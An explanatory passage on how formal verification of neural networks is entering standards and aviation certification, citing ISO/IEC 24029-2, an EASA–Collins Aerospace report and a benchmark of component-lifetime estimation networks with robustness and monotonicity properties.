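Formal methods have begun to enter standards and certification. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, sets out a methodology for using them to assess the robustness of neural networks. In the same year, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a technical report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. The report shows that a regulator is considering such proofs, though it is not a binding rule.

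Collins Aerospace explains in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues that developers of safety-critical aircraft functions must use high-assurance design and verification methods to get approval from the authorities. The company says that assessing a network's correctness and robustness is an important step towards showing that it has no unintended functions.

European law also requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks. The safeNLP benchmark's developers recommend that companies back up this disclosure with formal guarantees where possible, but this recommendation is not part of the law.

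The Collins Aerospace benchmark gives examples of more specific requirements. Its networks estimate how long an aircraft component will last from a series of sensor readings. Some properties require robustness when 2 to 16 readings change by 5 to 40 per cent. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction when readings shift steadily one way, or to stay within an expected range whenever the readings lie in given ranges. Engineers can compare each of these requirements with what they know about the component, which is much harder to do with a limit on how much each pixel in a photograph may change.
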